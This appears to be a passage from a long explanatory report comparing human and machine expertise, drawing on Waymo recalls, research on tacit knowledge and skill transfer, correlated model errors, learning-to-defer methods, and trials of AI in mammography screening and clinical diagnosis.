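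Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips, but the problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* cites the company's filing, which counts 11 further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California banned the cars from its freeways and that Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. No one was hurt, and the company was still working on a remedy in late November. The recurrence suggests that the cars lacked more than a single rule. Workers can close a lane with many combinations of cones, signs, parked trucks and police cars, and a human driver recognises the purpose behind all of them.

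#### Police directing traffic

Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that, before the California ban, a Waymo also tried to get around a highway patrol car performing a "traffic break". In a traffic break, a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls not knowing what the manoeuvre meant the first time, but slowing down and staying behind the police car anyway. Hogan had no rule for the manoeuvre and no information about the hazard ahead, but general knowledge about the police was enough. Of all the incidents, this one fits Brachman and Levesque's account best.

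In the May 2026 collision, a police officer signalled a car to stop at a junction, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car had received the information it needed but did not keep acting on it. People take for granted that an order still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight.

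Engineers can write that down as a rule, and Waymo finished updating its cars in early November. Hogan expects the company to solve such problems one by one, as people do when they learn to drive. But another rule would not be enough for some of Hogan's examples. If someone in ordinary clothes waves traffic through a red light, a driver has to judge who they are and why they are doing it.

These incidents show that software can still fail after it has learned the ordinary rules of the road, and that a machine may respond wrongly even when it has detected everything relevant. They do not show that people are safer in unusual scenes, because nobody has published how often Waymo's cars handle school buses or closed lanes correctly, or how often human drivers would fail in the same situations.

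### People who have information the model lacks

A person with extra information can improve on a model only by recognising that the model lacks it and giving it the right weight. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) introduces a test for whether experts have such information, and applies it to doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, for whom hospitals also use a standard risk score. The test pairs patients who have the same values on every factor in the score, then swaps the doctors' decisions about them. If many such swaps make the decisions less accurate, the doctors must have used something the score leaves out. The test indicated that they had, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall.

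*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) reports a similar result from an experiment with professional radiologists. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI program's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the program did not have. Seeing the history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the predictions did not consistently do so, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement.

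Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. They describe a study of the diagnosis of progressive brain disorders in which a statistical rule was right in 83 percent of new cases, while experienced clinicians with the same data were right in 58 percent. The clinicians improved to 75 percent when they also saw the rule's conclusion, but they would have done better to accept it every time. However, they had no facts beyond the rule's data, so they could hardly have found one that justified overruling it.

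Hiring managers have information that a job test lacks, because they meet the applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner. On average, the managers' mistakes or biases outweighed whatever they learned in interviews.

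A minority of people can use their information well even when the average person does not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on bail. When they overruled it, 90 percent of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent were more accurate than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events. An organisation that tracks overrides and their results could learn whose overrides to trust.

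People may also adjust a model's output too little when they have information it lacks, and too much when they don't. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) asked online participants to forecast demand for products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they had extra information. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 100 sales, and a shopkeeper who knows that a festival will add 40 guesses 130 unaided. Averaging the two gives 115, but the forecast should be 140. On an ordinary day, the same shopkeeper might guess 80 and lower a sound forecast of 100 to 90.

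This habit increased the participants' errors by between 20 and 61 percent. In a second experiment, telling participants which facts the algorithm had used reduced errors by 25 percent, because they could see what it was missing. In a third, participants learned to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for facts it lacked, as Meehl's observer does with the broken leg. This training reduced errors by 34 percent.

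## Passing expertise on and carrying it to new settings

A shopkeeper who knows about a festival can type it into a forecasting program in seconds. Passing on the skill of forecasting takes much longer. But expertise that is easy to pass on may not work in a new setting. A program that takes minutes to copy may fail at another hospital, while a surgeon who cannot explain her technique may use it successfully there.

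### Knowledge that experts cannot state

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued that people know many things they cannot tell, and called this knowledge tacit. His example was a cyclist, who can keep her balance without being able to say how, even if she holds a wrong theory of it. He explained tacit knowledge by how attention works. A batsman relies on his sense of the bat while he watches the ball, and if he looks at the bat instead, he misses. Experts likewise know the details of a skill mostly through the result those details produce together, so examining them one by one disrupts the performance.

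Recognition works the same way. People can pick out an acquaintance at a glance, though any description they give would fit millions of others. British police at the time had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among several. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but according to Polanyi this knowledge is useless until students learn to apply it at the bedside.

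Tacit knowledge can sometimes be discovered. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the separate acts in a skill, but a learner who has mastered each of them still has to find the knack of coordinating them.

### Getting rules out of specialists

Tacit knowledge was one cause of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in expert systems. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, calls the bottleneck the main reason such systems never became common. Businesses preferred ordinary databases because tables of facts are far easier to build and maintain than rules.

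The difficulty varied with the job. Cowan (2001), in *Expert Systems: Aspects of and Limitations to the Codifiability of Knowledge*, compares artisans, who reach a fixed goal by known steps, with repairers and strategists, whose expertise is harder to write down. In one success, a firm that processed gold, silver and platinum wanted a program to plan the route of each order through its machines. More than half of its orders were unique, so a library of standard plans would not have helped. Its planners stated several thousand rules, such as that metal made 10 percent thinner becomes 10 percent longer. (If the width stays the same, the true figure is about 11 percent.)

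The program's plans closely resembled those made by hand, but it reached them differently. To keep the search manageable, the builders had to sort the rules into levels and accept a satisfactory route instead of the best one. Eliciting the planners' knowledge therefore meant modelling their work as well as recording what they said. Cowan adds that some knowledge stays unwritten only because writing it down would cost more than it is worth.

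A written rule can also leave the tacit part of the job to its user. Under one of MYCIN's rules, which Cowan quotes, an organism is probably streptococcus if it stains a certain way, is round and grows in chains. Someone still has to look down the microscope and recognise a round organism growing in a chain.

In *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding*, Dreyfus (1981) argued that a formal model represents a beginner's understanding, rather than a simplified version of an expert's, as many of his fellow operations researchers thought. Experience eventually replaces that understanding with something quite different. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without consulting a rule. Dreyfus concluded that a talented expert will outperform any formal model in unstructured situations, where nobody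 can fully specify the relevant facts, options and goals. He still favoured models for routine decisions, to free experts for more important ones.

Dreyfus offered descriptions instead of experiments, and asked readers to check them against their own experience. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists they were modeled on, which is evidence against a general distrust of models. But this doesn't refute Dreyfus, because judging patients from 11 test scores is a highly structured task.

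### Learning under a teacher

Apprenticeship gets around the problem because the teacher does not have to state the whole skill. The teacher shows an example, the pupil tries, and the teacher corrects the attempt. Polanyi points out that an example always leaves a gap, which the pupil has to fill by working out which of its features matter. A pupil who does so has discovered something the teacher could not say. Medical students who learn to examine a chest by tapping it have to learn how to tap while also learning what the sound and feel mean.

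The US Air Force applied a similar idea to emergencies. According to Dreyfus, when it trained pilots for the new F-15 fighter, it used realistic scenarios instead of the strict procedures that pilots had previously memorised.

Apprenticeship is slow, and a teacher can supervise only a few pupils. Polanyi thought that an expert in classifying insects needed many years of professional practice. Pupils also end up with somewhat different skills, which makes treatment in a hospital less uniform but can help one doctor notice another's mistakes.

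Machine learning resembles apprenticeship more than an interview, because both work from examples. But a program trained on labelled scans can learn only from what the records contain, while an apprentice in the same department also sees the patient, asks questions and watches what the radiologist does when a scan is unreadable.

### Copying a model and pooling what copies learn

After training, all of a model's learned competence is stored as numbers in a file. Any suitable computer can load that file, and the thousandth copy costs hardly more than the second. Each copy carries over everything the model learned, including any faults and the skills nobody can put into words. But a copy may not be enough for a car with a different camera, because the numbers were fitted to the old camera's images.

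Geoffrey Hinton thinks that copying gives machines a decisive advantage over brains. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he calls digital computation immortal because the same model can run on new hardware when the old hardware fails. He calls computation mortal when it relies on the quirks of one particular piece of hardware, as a brain's does, because the knowledge is lost when that hardware fails. A mortal system can pass on its knowledge only by having a younger system imitate its outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful.

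Identical digital copies can also pool what they learn. Each copy studies different data and works out how its parameters, also called weights, should change. All the copies then make the same average change:

new weight = old weight + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

where Δ is the change one copy's data call for and n is the number of copies. If one copy's examples call for raising a weight by 0.04 and another's for lowering it by 0.01, both copies raise it by 0.015. They remain identical, and each has learned something from data that only the other saw.

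Averaging weights works only if corresponding weights have the same function in every copy. Suppose two networks both return whatever number they receive. Each has one unit for positive numbers, with input and output weights of +1, and one for negative numbers, with input and output weights of −1. If the units are in the opposite order in the second network, every +1 is averaged with a −1, so the combined network's weights are all zero and it outputs zero for every input. Two brains have even less in common, because no connection in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

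People have to use language instead, which is much slower. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits per second. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 trillion bits, which would take about 1,300 years to transmit at that rate. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the file is not useful knowledge and a listener already knows a great deal. In a 2025 lecture summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton said that machines are millions of times better than people at sharing knowledge.

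Hinton's argument describes training better than it describes what models do afterwards. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (2026), a Korean opinion piece on whether AI copies instantly share what they learn, objects that Hinton gives the public the impression of live learning across data centres. It also points out that different copies' experience may call for opposite changes. Averaging those changes may produce a compromise that suits neither copy's situation.

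These problems slow pooling more than they reduce its value. Engineers may need weeks to retrain and test the software for a fleet of driverless cars, but that is still far quicker than teaching the same lesson to several thousand drivers one at a time.

### How far human skill carries

People are supposed to have the advantage in new settings. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between similar tasks, from far transfer, between tasks that seem to have little in common. A mechanic who can repair a new model of a familiar engine shows near transfer. A chess player who planned a business better because of chess would show far transfer.

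After a century of research, psychologists still disagreed about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the failure to specify what "far" means. They describe nine dimensions of transfer. Three concern what is transferred: the kind of skill, how researchers measure the change in performance, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six concern the context. For a pilot who has learned in a simulator to diagnose a faulty altimeter, they might look like this:

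| Context | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | Another aircraft instrument | A gauge in a chemical plant |
| Place | The same simulator | A real cockpit |
| Time | The next day | Three years later |
| Purpose | Another training exercise | A flight with passengers |
| Company | With the same instructor | With an unfamiliar crew |
| Form | The same kind of display | A spoken description |

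A skill may transfer far in one respect and not at all in another, so Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate one overall effect for far transfer. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but nobody had tested the conditions that matter for many important questions.

Research on training children gives little reason to expect broad benefits from a narrow skill. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of chess, music and memory training and found small to moderate effects on thinking and school results, but the effects were smaller in better experiments. For chess, *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* reports an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, enough to put the average trained child ahead of about 63 percent of untrained ones. But almost none of the studies had an active control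 group, in which other children take up a different new activity, so the gain may come from excitement or extra attention. *Cognitive Training*, a later review by Sala and Gobet, estimates that most such training has an effect close to zero when studies include an active control group.

The result for music is disputed. *Cognitive enrichment through art* describes a later analysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues, which found that only a third of the studies in Sala and Gobet's music analysis were randomised trials of learning an instrument. The later analysis looked at children learning an instrument and found an effect of 0.26, but mathematics and general intelligence did not improve.

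These studies mostly concern schoolchildren, not experts, and test whether training improves the mind in general. A pilot changing aircraft needs only a much narrower transfer of skill, from one aircraft to another. Regulators still treat that transfer as uncertain and require airline pilots to hold a separate qualification for each type of airliner, although the course is shorter between types with similar cockpits. People move easily between settings that share the structure they learned and can fall back on general knowledge elsewhere, but expertise in one field does not make them experts in another.

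### Machines at new sites

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested the sepsis program that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off during the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, they showed that it did much worse on 38,455 earlier stays at the same hospital than its maker, the health records company Epic, had reported.

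Researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis program gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the program scored 0.63 at Michigan. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. At the threshold the hospital used, the program missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays. Epic later advised hospitals to train a new version on their own data before using it, in effect accepting that a program copied from elsewhere may not work well enough.

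A model can do worse at a new hospital because it has learned to recognise where an X-ray was taken instead of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a model on X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of the images from one and 1 percent of those from the other, and a network could tell almost perfectly where an image came from. A model can do well on such data by guessing "pneumonia" whenever an image seems to come from the first institution. Their model's AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.93 on new images from the two institutions and 0.82 on images from a third.

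Both results predate today's models, but the problem persists. The 2025 study by Subasri and colleagues of seven Toronto hospitals also found a harmful shift when a model trained at community hospitals was used at academic ones.

The evidence on driving is less clear. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was much larger in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but this difference does not measure transfer because the cities differ in their streets, their human drivers and how the company used its cars. Waymo also tests its cars in a new city with employees at the wheel before running them without drivers, so its driverless record begins after much of the adaptation. The car that drove into floodwater was in San Antonio, which is prone to flash floods and outside the five areas in the company's crash comparison. A new setting may have exposed that fault, but one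 incident is not enough to establish this.

Robots face a wider gap when they move from simulation to the real world. *When Autonomous Systems Meet Accuracy and Transferability through AI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported that most deep-learning models became drastically less accurate on new data or real tasks. Some robots now make the move very well. In April 2025, a racing drone from Delft University of Technology, flown by a neural network trained in simulation, beat three human former champions in Abu Dhabi. But its designers knew in advance what kind of course it would fly, so they could make the simulation resemble it.

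DARPA's programme is aimed at machines that must work in settings they did not train in. Noorani and colleagues note that most existing methods assume a small gap between simulation and reality, and that building and learning from a very realistic simulation takes too long when a mission is a day away. They propose training machines on what different settings have in common. Doors look different, for example, but they all give access to another space. In some of the planned tests, robots will train indoors or in a desert and then have to work in a forest.

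### When every copy fails together

Suppose a company runs 3,000 driverless vehicles, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day. It should expect three failures a day on average, whether or not the vehicles share a fault. What changes is how the failures are spread over time:

| | Failures are independent | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 3 | 3 |
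| Standard deviation | About 1.7 | About 95 |
| Days without a failure | About 5% | 99.9% |
| Days when all 3,000 fail | Practically never | 1 in 1,000 |

If N is the number of vehicles, p each one's chance of failing and ρ the correlation between any two of them, then

standard deviation = √(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

A correlation of 0.01 between vehicle failures raises the standard deviation of the number of stranded vehicles from 1.7 to 9.6. If failures were independent, ten recovery crews would be enough on almost every day. But no affordable number of crews could deal with 3,000 stranded vehicles. The backlog of requests during San Francisco's blackout suggests the same problem on a smaller scale.

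Real copies fall between the two columns. They have the same weaknesses but operate on different streets and in different weather, so a fault triggered by a flooded road will appear only where there is a flood. The danger is greatest when something affects every vehicle at once, such as a power failure, a change in the law or a bad update.

Buying a second model from another company gives only limited protection, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, chance would produce agreement a third of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the car-wash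 test, 42 of the 53 models gave the same wrong answer when asked once, so a majority vote among them would also have been wrong, although one question with two possible answers cannot measure correlation.

Correlated errors are a particular problem when one model checks another. If two models each err on 5 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both err on 0.25 percent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err on about 2.6 percent, roughly ten times as many. Human experts share errors too, since they read the same textbooks, but perhaps less often. For example, the fingerprint examiners seldom repeated one another's wrong exclusions.

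### One correction for every copy

Cars that run the same software share its faults, but this also makes the faults quick to correct. After one car drove into the flood in San Antonio, Waymo recalled thousands because their software had the same weakness. A driving instructor who corrects a pupil's bad habit improves only one driver, whereas a company can send a software correction to every car without bringing any of them to a garage.

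But a new version can spread a new fault to every car just as quickly, as Waymo's trouble with school buses showed. A faulty update can even prevent machines from receiving the fix. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the file within 80 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand.

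Companies can limit this risk by sending an update to a few vehicles first. If a new fault appears once in 1,000 vehicle-days, 30 cars driving for 100 days have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it. The whole fleet of 3,000 would produce as many vehicle-days in one day, but every car would be exposed to the new fault. With the smaller trial, the other 2,970 cars keep the fault the update is meant to fix for those 100 days, so a company has to judge whether that fault is more dangerous than one the update might introduce.

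## Whether human and machine together beat the better of the two

People and machines learn in different ways, so their errors may overlap less than those of two AI models. In *Hybrid Intelligence*, Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) expected work in the coming decades to combine people and machines for similar reasons. They defined success as complementary team performance, a better result than either achieves alone. In experiments, a person working with a machine has, on average, done better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

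### Different errors and a way to choose

A human and a machine together can beat the better of the two only if they make different errors and there is a way to tell whose answer to use. Suppose each is right on 90 cases out of 100. If both are wrong on the same ten, choosing between their answers can never get more than 90 right. If they are never wrong on the same case, at least one of them is always right, but a team that tosses a coin whenever they disagree will still average 90. To get all 100 right, the team has to choose correctly in all 20 disagreements.

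Now suppose that 95 percent of a hospital's cases are routine and 5 percent are unusual, and that the machine is better at the routine ones and the human at the unusual ones:

| | Routine cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 99% | 60% | 97.05% |
| Human alone | 96% | 90% | 95.7% |
| Machine on routine cases, human on unusual ones | 99% | 90% | 98.55% |

Perfect routing would halve the machine's errors. In practice, some unusual cases will stay with the machine and some routine ones will go to the human. Let s be the share of unusual cases that go to the human and f the share of routine ones. Each unusual case that goes to the human gains 30 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, and each routine one loses 3. The team's accuracy therefore differs from the machine's by

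0.05 × 0.30 × s − 0.95 × 0.03 × f = 0.015s − 0.0285f

so the team beats the machine only if s is more than 1.9 times f. Handing over cases at random makes s equal to f and leaves the team worse than the machine alone. The human is far better at unusual cases, but routine ones are 19 times as common.

Suppose the hospital manages to send the human 80 percent of the unusual cases and only 10 percent of the routine ones. The team then beats the machine, although about 70 percent of the cases the human sees are routine. The table shows what happens to this team if the human or the machine changes:

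| | Condition for beating the machine | Team | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | s > 1.9f | 97.97% | 97.05% |
| Disuse cuts the human's score on unusual cases to 75% | s > 3.8f | 97.37% | 97.05% |
| The machine reaches 88% on unusual cases | s > 28.5f | 98.25% | 98.45% |

If people lose skill when a machine does most of the work, the team loses much of its advantage. If the machine improves instead, the same routing does harm, even though the human is still slightly better at unusual cases. The hospital would benefit from sending the human 80 percent of the unusual cases only if it sent fewer than 3 percent of the routine ones.

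These conditions treat all errors as equally serious. If an error on an unusual case does ten times as much harm as one on a routine case, s has to exceed only 0.19f with the original figures, and even random routing would reduce total harm.

A team could achieve more than 98.55 percent. If the human's and the machine's errors were independent within each kind of case, at least one of them would be right on 99.76 percent of all cases. But to use that advantage, the team would have to know which of them was right on each case, which is much harder than recognising that a case is unusual.

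### Averaging two estimates

When the answer is a number, a team can combine two estimates without deciding which is better. In the earlier example of estimating a distance, the person had an upward bias of 2 metres and noise of 6 metres, the machine had an upward bias of 5 metres and no noise, and their mean squared errors were 40 and 25. Averaging each pair of estimates puts the bias midway between the two and halves the person's noise:

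((2 + 5)/2)² + (6/2)² = 12.25 + 9 = 21.25

The average is more accurate than either estimate, even though both are biased in the same direction. If the machine's estimates were 5 metres too low instead, the biases would partly cancel and the error would fall to 11.25. In the original example, giving the machine's estimate twice the weight of the person's reduces the error to 20, the lowest possible with fixed weights.

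Averaging helps here only because nobody has corrected the machine's bias. Once engineers have removed it, averaging in the person's estimates would raise the mean squared error from 0 to 10. Averaging actions can also be disastrous, because if one driver would swerve left around an obstacle and the other would swerve right, the average is to drive straight into it.

*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports a test of averaging in which researchers gave equal weight to an AI program's probability that part of a fetus's brain was missing and a senior clinician's confidence that it was. The combined score was right in 98.1 percent of cases, compared with 96.8 percent for senior clinicians alone and 97 percent for the program alone. The comparison used only 100 cases, so the gain amounts to about one case. The program's figure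 was an average across several datasets, so it may not be strictly comparable.

### Learning to defer

A simple way to route cases is for the machine to hand over those it is least confident about, but this method doesn't account for whether the human would do any better. Both may misread a blurred scan, while a specialist may easily recognize a rare disease that the machine is unsure about.

In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), engineers train the system to take the human's abilities into account. They need past cases with both the correct answer and the human's answer. In a simple version, the system either answers each case or defers to the human. It receives a penalty of 1 if it answers wrongly or if it defers and the human was wrong, plus a small charge c for the human's time whenever it defers. To minimise the total, it should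 defer when

(chance that the human is right) − c > (chance that the machine is right)

With a charge of 0.05, the rule works like this on three cases:

| Case | Machine's chance of being right | Human's chance of being right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 60% | 90% | Defer |
| Blurred scan | 60% | 55% | Answer |
| Fairly clear scan | 85% | 97% | Defer |

A rule based only on the machine's confidence would treat the rare disease and the blurred scan alike. If the machine deferred to the human whenever its confidence fell below 70 percent, it would also keep the fairly clear scan, on which the human is more likely to be right.

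Engineers can train the part of a machine that answers cases together with the part that selects which cases to defer to a person. This training can favor accuracy on the cases people get wrong, so the team may improve even as the machine becomes less accurate by itself. Such a machine is designed to complement the human, which makes it a worse replacement if the human is unavailable.

The method needs a lot of data about people. If 5 percent of cases are unusual, 10,000 past cases contain only about 500 of them, and colleagues may differ in how well they handle those. The system also relies on the human's past performance, so if it learned to defer when the human scored 90 percent on unusual cases, it will keep deferring after lack of practice has cut that score to 75 percent. It may also misclassify a case unlike anything in its training as routine and keep it instead of deferring.

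### The average result of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' g, an effect size measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

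The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The result varied with the task and with who was better alone:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
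| Human better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 results concerned creative tasks, so the gain on them could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a machine can do the routine parts while the person supplies the ideas. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision.

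Two experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI show how much it matters whether people or AI are better alone. In recognising birds, AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was again right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. If their errors had been independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews. Both tasks left room to beat the better of the two, but people and AI together did so only with birds.

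Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, which is plausible but untested. The person had the final say in more than 95 percent of the systems. That alone may explain the loss when the machine is the better of the two. Confidence scores and explanations from the AI, which many researchers had hoped would help, made no significant difference.

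The average does not show what well-designed combinations can do. Results varied greatly between experiments, and only three assigned separate parts of the task to people and machines in advance. Those three showed an average gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to +0.87, is too wide to tell whether dividing tasks this way produces a gain or a loss. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither people nor machines can do alone.

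The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint dated 26 October, combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Removing outlying experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

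Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. But those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, both analyses found the same pattern with very different machines, so better AI has not been enough to make human and machine together beat the better of the two.

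### Breast cancer screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI gave a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent had a single reader. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

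*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading, and cut the amount of reading by 44 percent. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate is not enough to show a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that come to light before the next round.

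Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for almost 106,000 women, whom the trial had assigned at random to one method or the other:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
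| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 percent worse. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, though the increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

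The larger German study PRAIM divided the work differently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the examinations of more than 460,000 women. The AI tagged examinations as normal if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. For those it rated highly suspicious, a safety net alerted radiologists only if they had already judged the examination unsuspicious. The AI did not classify the rest. The researchers call this approach "decision referral", and they cite an earlier test on past mammograms in which the approach did better than either AI or radiologists alone.

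With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some preferred it for examinations already tagged as normal, so the researchers corrected for this statistically. More than half of the additional cancers were at an early stage called ductal carcinoma in situ, and some of these would never have become dangerous.

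The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the radiologists would otherwise have missed. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal. To find them, they recalled 1,905 women, or about 95 for each cancer, compared with about six for each cancer among the remaining examinations. Human reading of the examinations tagged as normal, which correspond to the routine cases in the worked example, added little and caused many false alarms.

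Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and the recall rate would have been 15 percent lower. This supports dividing the cases between radiologists and AI, but also replacing radiologists on more than half of them.

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested AI alone, so neither can show that radiologists and AI together outperform either alone. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, did test it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI plus one radiologist found 4 percent more cancers there than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2 percent fewer. The combination thus found about 6 percent more cancers than AI alone, but the confidence intervals overlap, and a complete comparison would also need to count false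 alarms.

### Doctors who did worse than the AI they used

Studies of written medical cases have more often also tested AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians such cases and let half of them use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians' median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

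In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring to test whether a better way of working together would help. They customised GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the physician's and comment on the differences. Physicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 percent without AI. The AI alone scored 87 percent according to the results section, or 90 percent according to the abstract. Its lead over the teams was not statistically significant, but the teams showed no sign of beating it.

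In the trial, the researchers told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis was not independent. If an AI follows a physician's mistaken first impression, their errors become more alike and the second opinion loses much of its value.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) reports a more recent trial with a much stronger model. In it, 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Specialists had rated the possible actions in each case by how much they would help or harm the patient.

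Physicians did better with access to AI than without it, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. They averaged only 1.8 exchanges with the AI on cases where they used it, and some with access never used it.

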